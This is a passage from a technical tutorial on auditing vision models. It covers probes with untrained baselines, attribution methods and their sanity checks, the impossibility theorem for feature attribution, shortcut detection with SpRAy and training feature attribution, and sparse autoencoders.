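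Another approach measures how hard it is for a probe to learn the labels, as well as how accurately it predicts them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. One way to compute this is to send the labels in batches. Before each batch, the probe is trained on the labels already sent. Each label in the new batch then adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. Without a probe, sending 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels takes 1,000 bits. If two probes end up equally accurate, the one that needed more examples to get there has the higher total.

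### What 92% against 85% shows

Suppose a probe for water in the background scores 92% on a ResNet-50 that was trained from random weights and 85% on the untrained baseline. Half the test images have water, so guessing would score 50%.

The feature is present in the trained model. But a probe on the untrained model already reaches 85%, which accounts for 35 of the 42 points above chance, so reporting the 92% as something the model learned would be misleading. Water backgrounds tend to be bluer and smoother than forest ones, and random layers preserve a lot of information about colour. A probe on raw pixels could help show how much of the 85% comes from these simple cues.

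Training apparently made the feature easier to decode. The error fell from 15% to 8%, a 47% reduction from the baseline (1 − 8/15). Whether chance could explain this difference depends partly on the size of the test. With 1,000 independent test images, the standard error of the seven-point gap is about 1.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 images, it is about 4.5 points, and the gap could easily be noise. The baseline may also vary between random draws of the untrained network. If different draws scored between 83% and 87%, the claim would stand, but if one scored 91%, it would be doubtful.

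Small test sets are a problem in this literature. Konz and colleagues tested their probe for fine detail next to smooth surface on only 20 images, so each image accounted for five points of its score. This is another reason to be cautious about their finding that removing 10,000 training images did not affect that feature.

If a probe scored 85% on the trained network and 92% on the untrained one, the feature would still be present, but training would have made it harder to decode. If a model starts from pretrained weights, the baseline for measuring the effect of later training is the pretrained model. Nolting and colleagues took DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on general images, and trained it to tell gorillas apart. Their probes for a gorilla's sex did about as well on the original DINOv3 as on the gorilla-trained version, so the gorilla training did not create the feature.

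The gorilla training changed how the network represents sex. The sex directions before and after that training had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the first layer, where 1 means identical, but only 0.25 in the last. Probes fitted to one version of the model also worked well on the other through most of the network, but did worse near the output. Probe scores can therefore be equal for two versions of a model even when they represent a feature quite differently.

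### Which features training strengthens

Hermann and Lampinen's experiments are still the most informative on this question because they controlled exactly how each feature was related to the label. Their main image set combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, with 100 images of each combination. They trained each AlexNet or ResNet-50 to classify one feature, froze it, and fitted linear probes for all three features using images in which the features were unrelated to each other. For each probe, they tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty.

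In the untrained networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, then shape, then texture. Training strengthened whichever feature the task required. When two features each predicted the label perfectly, the network favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and training sometimes weakened the less favoured one.

The features that the trained networks favored were also the ones easier to decode from the untrained networks. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that probing an untrained network could therefore predict, with little computation, which features a model might use. The idea is useful, but they tested only two pairs of features, and both would match by chance one time in four.

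In another experiment, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second was only correlated with it. Probes for the second feature generally did no better on the trained network than on an untrained one, and often did worse. Raising the correlation made little difference until it was very high. When the two features matched with probability 0.9, training slightly strengthened the second one.

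In real data, spurious features are often easier to detect than the core feature but less reliable. To study this, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 binary inputs instead of images. Each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and a hard one, which depended on whether inputs matched. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy feature agreed with the label. They measured the network's reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative.

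The network relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one when the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, even though the hard feature predicted the label better. Probes then had difficulty decoding the hard feature. Nonlinear probes trained on four times as many examples did only slightly better, so the limits of linear probes don't explain the result. However, probes could still decode one of the inputs that make up a feature with about 80% accuracy, even when that feature was useless for the task.

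Despite these results, networks don't always erase features they don't use. In the later experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, a core feature could often still be decoded from a model that ignored it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether a network represents a feature more strongly when its output depends more on that feature. They trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. Both features were equally important to the task, and the networks learned both perfectly.

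The experiment measured a feature's strength as the share of the variation in the representation that its value accounts for. The easy feature had a far larger share than the hard one, and its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. In a plot of the two directions in which the representations varied most, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature. The plot showed almost no trace of the hard feature, so someone looking at it would have concluded that the network had learned only one.

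Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap between how strongly it represented the easy and hard features, but didn't close it. Similar biases appeared in image networks and transformers, although some combinations of architecture and task reversed them. An auditor therefore can't rank features by importance based on how strongly a network represents them.

### When the probe misses a feature that is there

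A feature that accounts for little of the variation in a model's representations is easy to miss when comparing whole representations. University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* gives an example with pictures that combine everyday objects with the styles of artworks. For each picture, the researchers took a vision transformer's 768-number summary vector and searched for the picture with the most similar vector. In the late layers of all five models they tested, the closest match had the same style less than 1% of the time.

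They then used style labels to train a linear map that reduces the 768 numbers to 256, and repeated the search on its output. The closest match now had the same style about 88% of the time. The plain search compares the whole vector, so differences between objects can outweigh differences in style. The trained map gives more weight to the directions that vary with style.

The style information was clearly present, but the 88% doesn't show that training produced it. Style here includes colours and textures, which random layers may preserve, so the result would need to be compared with an untrained baseline. The separation was also incomplete. As the style probes improved, a larger share of their remaining mistakes were pictures of the same kind of object, which suggests that some information about the object remained.

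Averaging over the image can prevent even a trained probe from detecting a feature. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, showed this with SigLIP, a frozen image encoder that divides an image into 729 patches. In their main test, each image had one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The probe had to report the target's colour and shape together, such as "red circle". Other objects shared its colour or its shape, but none had both.

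The usual method averages the patch representations. If the target covers *M* of the *N* patches and changing it moves the representations of those *M* patches by Δ on average, the averaged vector moves by only about (*M*/*N*)Δ. For a target that covers nine of the 729 patches, this is about 1.2% of Δ. The average also includes all the variation from the other objects.

Their alternative is a foveated probe, named after the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. After the patches are normalised, the probe uses a learned vector *q* to weight them, then adds them up. Patch *i*, with representation *xᵢ*, gets a weight proportional to exp(*q·xᵢ*/*T*), where *T* controls how sharply the weights concentrate on a few patches. The probe learns *q* from the class labels alone, without any labels for the target's location. For comparison, they also averaged only the patches in the target's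 true location to see how much information was available there.

They scored images in pairs that differed in the target and counted a pair as correct only if the probe got both images right. They also ran one version with only black shapes and another with real photographs. In the photograph version, each pair of questions asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, and the text of the question determined *q*.

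| Input to the probe | Colour and shape | Shape only | Colours in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 58.9% | 4.3% |
| SigLIP's own summary vector | 3.2% | 53.6% | 3.8% |
| Foveated | 93.5% | 93.7% | 17.0% |
| Patches at the true location | 99.3% | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| Guessing | 2.8% | 25% | 1% |

SigLIP's patches contained information about which colour goes with which shape, but averaging them made it inaccessible. An auditor who saw only the first two rows of the table might have concluded that SigLIP does not represent this information. A more powerful classifier on the averaged vector would not have solved the problem, since the table's classifiers were already nonlinear. With a linear classifier, the foveated probe still scored 94.1% on colour and shape, while a probe on the average of all patches scored 2.8%.

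On the photographs, the probe got only a third of the pairs right even with the true location, which Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute largely to noisy labels and objects with several colours. The foveated probe was still about four times as accurate as the averaged vector. We can't conclude from these scores that SigLIP's training was responsible, because the colour and shape of a small object are also visible in the raw pixels of its patches.

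A low probe score supports only a narrow conclusion, such as "a linear probe could not decode this feature from the last layer's activations, averaged across patches". Before claiming that a feature is absent, an auditor should at least probe other layers and individual patches. If the feature's location in the image is known, probing only those patches is a quick way to check whether averaging caused the low score.

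### Why decodability does not show use

The auditor chooses the probe's labels and fits its weights to them, but the model's later layers may not combine the same activations in the same way. In their binary experiments, Hermann and Lampinen measured which features the network relied on separately from which features a probe could decode. When the easy feature had no relationship to the training label, the network relied on the hard one, but a probe could still decode the easy feature with fairly high accuracy.

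The probe's direction may also represent something correlated with the feature. Adult male gorillas are larger than females, so a probe for sex might partly detect body size. If the model used that direction to identify gorillas, it would be using size, and the label "sex" would be misleading. A more accurate probe would not rule this out, because size helps predict sex.

Nolting and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of whether the model uses a gorilla's sex to identify it. They shifted the model's activations along the sex direction and checked whether the model then matched the photograph to a different gorilla.

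## Attribution maps and what they can show

An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a number for its contribution to one of the model's outputs, such as the "waterbird" score for a photograph of a gull. Researchers usually draw the numbers as a heatmap over the image. An auditor can make a map without first naming a feature, which editing an image or training a probe would require. There are several ways to define a contribution, and they can give very different maps.

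### From the gradient to integrated gradients

Let *S*(*x*) be the model's score for one label on the image *x*. The simplest map is the gradient,

*G_i*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x_i*,

which is the rate at which the score changes when pixel value *i* changes slightly. A colour image has three values per pixel. Krishna and Kamath (2026), in *Interpretability*, a university lecture, give the usual recipe for drawing the map, which is to take the absolute value of each gradient and keep the largest of the three.

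The gradient can be zero even for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although reducing *x* to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Their solution, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline *x*′ that stands for the absence of information, usually a black image. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far each pixel value has moved:

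IG*_i*(*x*) = (*x_i* − *x_i*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x_i* dα.

A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The resulting attributions add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), a property known as completeness. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the single input gets the full attribution of 1.

### A calculation with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model's score is their product, *S* = *x*₁*x*₂. For the image (1, 0.5), the score is 0.5. The gradient is *x*₂ for pixel 1 and *x*₁ for pixel 2.

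With a black baseline, the line runs through the points (α, 0.5α), so

IG₁ = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 0.5α dα = 0.25,

IG₂ = (0.5 − 0) × ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.25.

The pixels share the score equally. The same calculation with other baselines gives different results.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
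| White (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The model and the image are the same in every row, but pixel 2 gets a positive, zero or negative value depending on the baseline. Any pixel that matches the baseline gets zero, because *x_i* − *x_i*′ is zero. With a black baseline, the plumage of a black cormorant would therefore get almost nothing, even if the classifier relied on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, which here means black. This makes the sum of the attributions easier to interpret, but the plumage would still get almost nothing.

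The path from the baseline to the image also matters. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to *x*₁, which is smaller all the way along. An alternative is to change the inputs one at a time and average over every possible order, which gives each input half the credit. This average is the Shapley value, which the popular method SHAP approximates. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives sets of axioms that do identify it uniquely. An auditor who uses the method would still have to choose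 a baseline.

### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser map that starts from a network's last convolutional layer instead of its pixels. That layer computes its channels on a small grid of positions. Let *A_k*(*i*, *j*) be the activation of channel *k* at position (*i*, *j*), and let *Z* be the number of positions. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, then adds up the weighted channels at each position and replaces negative totals with zero:

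*a_k* = (1/*Z*) Σ*_i,j* ∂*S*/∂*A_k*(*i*, *j*),

map(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ*_k* *a_k* *A_k*(*i*, *j*)).

For a ResNet-50 with images 224 pixels wide, the grid is 7×7, and software stretches it to cover the image. This network averages each channel over the grid and then applies its linear readout. The gradient for channel *k* at every position is therefore the readout's weight for that channel divided by *Z*, so Grad-CAM amounts to applying the readout at each position separately. Before negative values are set to zero, the totals at the 49 positions add up to the score minus the readout's constant term.

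Grad-CAM removes negative values, so if a waterbird is standing on land, the map for "waterbird" won't show how much the land counted against that label. The positions on the map are also less precise than they look, because an activation in the last layer can depend on pixels far outside its own square of the grid.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation to audit image classifiers. The method starts with the score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed to its activation. If a unit holds 6 points of the score, and two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they get 4 and 2 points. The total stays the same at every layer, down to the pixels.

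Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that give the same output for every image can get different maps from this method, because the division depends on how each network is built. This is a serious fault in a map meant to describe how outputs depend on inputs. It matters less if the auditor wants to know how a particular network computes its output.

### A location is not a feature

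Krishna and Kamath show Grad-CAM maps for Waterbirds in which the background is the most prominent region. This fits the known bias in the dataset, but the maps don't show whether the model responds to water, to the colour blue or to smooth surfaces. A map that highlights a gull's wing has the same limitation, because the wing's colour, texture and outline occupy many of the same pixels and the map gives each pixel only one number.

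The score can sometimes be divided among properties of the image as well as its pixels. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, did this for D2Neighbors, a simple detector of manufacturing defects. D2Neighbors compares the pixels of a product photograph with those of defect-free examples, and gives a higher score when even the closest examples differ greatly from the photograph. The researchers added a step that converts the image into a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and then back into pixels. This doesn't change the detector's output, but it lets relevance propagation divide the score among the patterns too.

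The pixel maps mostly highlighted the real defects, along with some irrelevant background. In the combined maps, the background's share came mainly from the finest patterns. To test whether the detector depended on fine detail, Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths it away. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the detector's input raised its F1 score with the new shrinking method to 0.93.

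The pixel maps alone would not have pointed to fine detail. But this approach works only for properties that someone can separate out of the image with a formula, such as coarse and fine patterns. There is no equally simple formula for "striped" or "water".

### Does the map depend on the model?

A map can look convincing without depending much on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, which erases what it learned. In their main example, they took an Inception v3 image network trained on ImageNet, randomised it block by block from output to input, and compared the new maps with the originals at each stage. If randomising the weights doesn't change a map, the map can't help anyone debug the network.

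They also shuffled the training labels of two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. Networks trained on the shuffled labels memorised more than 95% of them but did no better than chance on new images. If an attribution method produces the same maps for these networks as for networks trained on the correct labels, its maps can't explain how the images relate to their labels.

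| Method | Maps after randomising the weights | Maps after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change substantially | Change substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Change | Change, becoming more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly change | Change somewhat, but still highlight most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients | Still show the object's outline, but the signs change | Still show the object's outline, but the signs change |

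Guided backpropagation computes a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both methods hardly changed when the network's weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

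The outline survives in integrated gradients because of the formula. With a black baseline, *x_i* − *x_i*′ is the image itself, so the map is the image multiplied by the averaged gradients, even when those gradients are random. The ranking of the signed values lost all similarity to the original almost as soon as the top layers became random, but someone looking at absolute values could easily miss this. Relevance propagation has a similar weakness. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), its maps still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were random, although a modified version of the method removed much of that structure.

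Researchers disagree about how much these tests prove. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats passing them as a minimum requirement for any explanation method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures may come from the tasks rather than the methods. In images of handwritten digits, for example, almost every pixel that isn't black belongs to the digit, so a map that multiplies by the image has to highlight the digit, whatever the model computes. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises randomising from the output downwards.

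Whether a method passes can also depend on how one measures similarity. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that numerical measures sometimes distinguished maps that looked alike. Conversely, by one common measure of image similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, although Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing.

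It is also unclear how much a good map should change when the weights are randomized. If only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond to the same edges and textures. Hermann and Lampinen found with probes that even a completely untrained network preserves a lot of information about an image, so an accurate map for such a network might still resemble the image. A failed check is a good reason not to rely on a method for that kind of model and image, but it's weaker evidence against the method in general. If a method passes, its maps depend on the weights but may still highlight the wrong pixels.

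### The impossibility theorem

Auditors often use a map to predict how the output would change if part of the image changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can't support such predictions without further assumptions. By linear, they mean that when a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

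The theorem concerns an image *x*, one of its pixels, and a range of values within δ of that pixel's current value. Suppose the output could depend on the pixel in two ways within this range, *g*₀ and *g*₁. For example, the output might stay flat or rise. The auditor looks at the pixel's attribution and uses any rule at all to choose between them. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity is the probability of correctly choosing *g*₀, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly choosing *g*₁, each for the least favourable model. Someone who ignored the map and tossed a coin would get 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. So no rule based on the attribution can guarantee better results than guessing.

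The theorem assumes that the pixel can take values beyond the range on both sides and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range, as a black baseline usually does. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that follow *g*₀ or *g*₁ within the range and continue in two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

A model with a single input shows why the theorem holds. Completeness requires the attribution to equal *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), whatever the function does near *x*. If *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 0, the attribution is 1 for a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1, for one that reaches 1 halfway and then stays flat, and for one that climbs to 2 and is falling through 1 at *x*. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case in a similar way. They fix the model's behaviour near the image, then adjust it elsewhere to produce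 any attribution they like.

This is a worst-case result, and attribution might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on three sets of small images by changing single pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effects about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, did no better on images, though they sometimes did much better on tables of data. But auditors rarely need to know the effect of a single pixel. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiments don't test whether a map can identify an influential region, such as the background.

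The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes. In the flat example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the gradient of 0 at *x* = 2 correctly shows that small changes have no effect, while an attribution of 1 correctly gives the difference in output from the baseline. Most attribution methods also work correctly on linear models.

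The auditor can also run the model repeatedly on altered images. If ε is the smallest effect worth finding and *L* limits how fast the output can change, *n* random changes to one pixel detect the effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))*ⁿ*.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, each try succeeds 40% of the time, so five tries give a 92% chance of success. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that an auditor searching ten pixels jointly would need about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%. Because the number of runs needed for a blind search grows quickly with the number of pixels, a map can still be useful for suggesting which region to edit first.

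### Turning many maps into a finding

A single heatmap may reflect one odd photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy to find patterns across a dataset. It computes a relevance map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups similar maps together. A large gap between successive eigenvalues from the clustering indicates that the groups are well separated. A person then inspects the groups that stand out.

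"Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn" applied SpRAy to the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older method that doesn't use a deep network. SpRAy found four groups of maps. One highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted a source tag, a small line of copyright text, with one group for portrait photographs and one for landscape. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, and nobody had noticed it before.

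The researchers confirmed the finding by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but hardly changed a deep network's output. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". They call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

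The deep network also had a shortcut. Its aeroplane maps fell into distinct groups, one of which highlighted the padding that the researchers had added to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had already looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem, so the clustering helped. But the clustering compares maps position by position, so it probably works best for cues that stay in one place, such as tags and borders. Maps that highlight a patch of water might not form a clear group if the water appears in a different part of each photograph.

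### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Kauffmann and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in models that learn representations without class labels. These models have no class score to divide, so the researchers explained why a model treats two images as similar. They measured similarity by the dot product of the two representations and extended relevance propagation to divide this similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image.

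PubMedCLIP is a model trained on medical images and their captions. The similarity it computed between two chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients came largely from text printed on both images. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations was 88.6% accurate overall. All the COVID-19 cases came from the more varied of its two data sources, and the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of healthy patients' images from that source as COVID-19, though this was only ten of 25 test images. The classifier might also have recognised the source by something other than text.

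The researchers have better evidence for CLIP, the general model that PubMedCLIP is based on. The maps suggested that CLIP relied on a logo in pictures of garbage trucks. The researchers added the logo to every truck picture, so it no longer helped distinguish the types of truck, and trained classifiers on the representations of several models.

| Model | Original truck pictures | Logo on every picture |
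|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive channels | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, trained on images alone | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins, trained on images alone | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

The other models barely changed, so the logo didn't simply make the pictures harder to classify. Removing the text-sensitive channels from an early layer of CLIP also eliminated nearly all of its drop, which supports the idea that CLIP was relying on text.

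In fish pictures, the maps for CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins highlighted people rather than fish. On a subset of pictures that all contained people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for SimCLR and 7.5 for Barlow Twins. It also fell by 2.0 points for the network trained with labels, so part of the decline may be because these pictures were harder. Kauffmann and colleagues describe their work as the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in detectors of unusual images.

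### Linking a prediction to regions of training images

All these maps can highlight only what is in the tested image, so they may miss a model's dependence on something that is absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, demonstrate this with a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They added a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep, but not to the test pictures. The network learned to use the square and often labelled sheep without it as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, because there was no red square to highlight.

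Their alternative, training feature attribution, draws the map on a training image instead. For each training image, it calculates how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on that image, and does the same for the test image. If the two changes point in similar directions, training on the first image should also help with the second. The score for the pair is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the two losses,

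*s* = cos(∇_θ *L*(*x*_train), ∇_θ *L*(*x*_test)),

where θ stands for the weights and *L* for the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The map is then the gradient of *s* with respect to the pixels of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares.

Bacha and George also tested the maps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They kept the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map rated most influential, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the result. On average, the loss on the test image fell by 0.078. When they kept a random 20% of pixels instead, it rose by 0.083. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.108 to 0.215, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Once they kept 70%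 of the pixels, there was no clear difference between using the map and choosing pixels at random.

This supports a claim about the effect of one more training step, not the stronger claim that those pixels taught the network the feature. To test the stronger claim, an auditor could cover the highlighted regions in the training images and retrain the network from the same starting weights. The feature might still appear, even if training produced it, because the network could learn it from other images, as seemed to happen with snakes in the experiment by Konz and colleagues.

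## Finding features nobody listed in advance

An auditor can look for unlisted features by searching the representation itself. The auditor divides it into parts, finds the images that activate each part most strongly, and looks for what those images have in common. This can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects, which a probe can't do. It can also suggest which property a part responds to, whereas an attribution map identifies only a region of the image.

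### Single neurons and synthesised images

The simplest part to examine is one activation, which researchers often call a neuron. The auditor runs thousands of photographs through the model and looks at the ones that activate the neuron most. If these photographs show zebras, tabby cats and striped shirts, the neuron may respond to stripes.

Network Dissection (2017) automatically names the concept a neuron responds to by comparing the places where the neuron is active with outlines of labelled concepts in a large set of images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that it can find only the concepts in the labelled set, so the auditor still depends on a list made in advance.

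Feature visualisation synthesises an image instead of searching for one, by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase a neuron's activation. The result can mislead because the neuron may respond strongly to a synthesised pattern that never occurs in the photographs the model normally receives. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, object that these images provide no way to check whether the patterns in them drive the model's behaviour, and cite work by Geirhos on their unreliability. Borowski and colleagues reported in 2021 that real photographs explained the activations of convolutional networks better than synthesised images did.

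A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, whichever images the auditor uses. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A layer with 768 activations can have only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. If each image contains only a few of the features, every feature can have its own direction with little interference. Each neuron then contributes to the directions of many features.

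Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. Water has the direction (1, 0), feathers (0, 1) and stripes (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for water and stripes, and the second for feathers and stripes. Neither neuron represents a single feature, although each direction does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to find these directions from the vision model's activations, without labels. The vision model stays frozen during this training. The SAE processes a list of activations *x* in three steps and is trained to minimize a loss.

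1. The encoder computes a score for every direction, *h* = *E*(*x* − *c*) + *e*. The matrix *E* has one row per direction, and *c* and *e* are learned constants.
2. The sparsity rule turns most of the scores into zeros. The basic version replaces negative scores with zero, *z_j* = max(0, *h_j*). A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest scores.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the remaining scores, *x̂* = *c* + Σ*_j* *z_j d_j*, where *d_j* is direction *j*.
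4. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*_j* *z_j*. The first part measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises using many directions or large scores. A TopK SAE can do without the penalty because it already limits the number of active directions.

Researchers usually call each *d_j* a feature, but "direction" is safer until someone has tested whether *d_j* tracks a property of images.

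Suppose a TopK SAE with *k* = 1 has learned the three directions above. For simplicity, its constants are zero and its encoder uses the same directions as its decoder. For a patch with activations (1.2, 1.6), the encoder's scores are 1.2 for water, 1.6 for feathers and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0 for stripes. The SAE keeps only stripes, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the patch's activations exactly. For a patch with activations (1.9, 0.3), the scores are 1.9, 0.3 and 1.38. The SAE keeps only water and returns (1.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.09.

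The penalty in the basic version favours the same answer for the first patch. Scores of 1.2 for water and 1.6 for feathers would also rebuild it perfectly, but they add up to 2.8 instead of 2.0. With λ = 0.1, the loss would be 0.28 rather than 0.20.

The SAE in this example would wrongly detect stripes in a patch that really contained water and feathers at those strengths, because the two activations would be the same. The method relies on such combinations being rare. This is a particular problem for an auditor looking for spurious features, because spurious features tend to appear together with the core feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists the merging of concepts that occur together as a known failure of SAEs. An SAE trained on the Waterbirds training images could learn one direction for "waterbird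 on water", so it would be better to train it on images where birds and backgrounds vary independently.

### Dictionary size, and patches or whole images

The set of directions is called the dictionary, and the auditor chooses its size. Stevens and colleagues used 32 times as many directions as activations (24,576 for a layer with 768 activations), and Colin and colleagues used ten times as many.

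A larger dictionary can represent rarer properties, but it may also split one property among several directions. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which might become one direction for stripes and another for the belly. A general direction can also be inactive on cases that a more specific direction covers. If an SAE has a direction for gulls, its "bird" direction might not activate on them. An auditor who looked only at "bird" could then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat gulls as birds.

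The auditor also chooses what each list of activations describes, such as a whole image or a single patch. Klotz and colleagues trained their SAEs on one list per image. Stevens and colleagues trained theirs on individual patches, which lets an auditor see where in a photograph a direction is active. A simple way to score a whole image with a patch-level SAE is to take the highest score among the image's patches.

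Most studies of vision models look at the later layers, but *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses TopK SAEs to study every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2 (a vision transformer trained on images without labels or captions).

### Giving a direction a name

An SAE produces thousands of unnamed directions. People usually name one by looking at the images or patches that activate it most, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this works only when the direction is active in a specific part of the image. If it is active almost everywhere, those examples reveal little about what it represents.

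Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted an automatic method from language research. They divided each photograph into a 4×4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model then received the captions for five photographs that strongly activated a direction, and the direction's activation in each square, and named what the active squares had in common. To test this name, the language model used it to predict the activations in ten new photographs, five that strongly activated the direction and five chosen at random. The direction's naming score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

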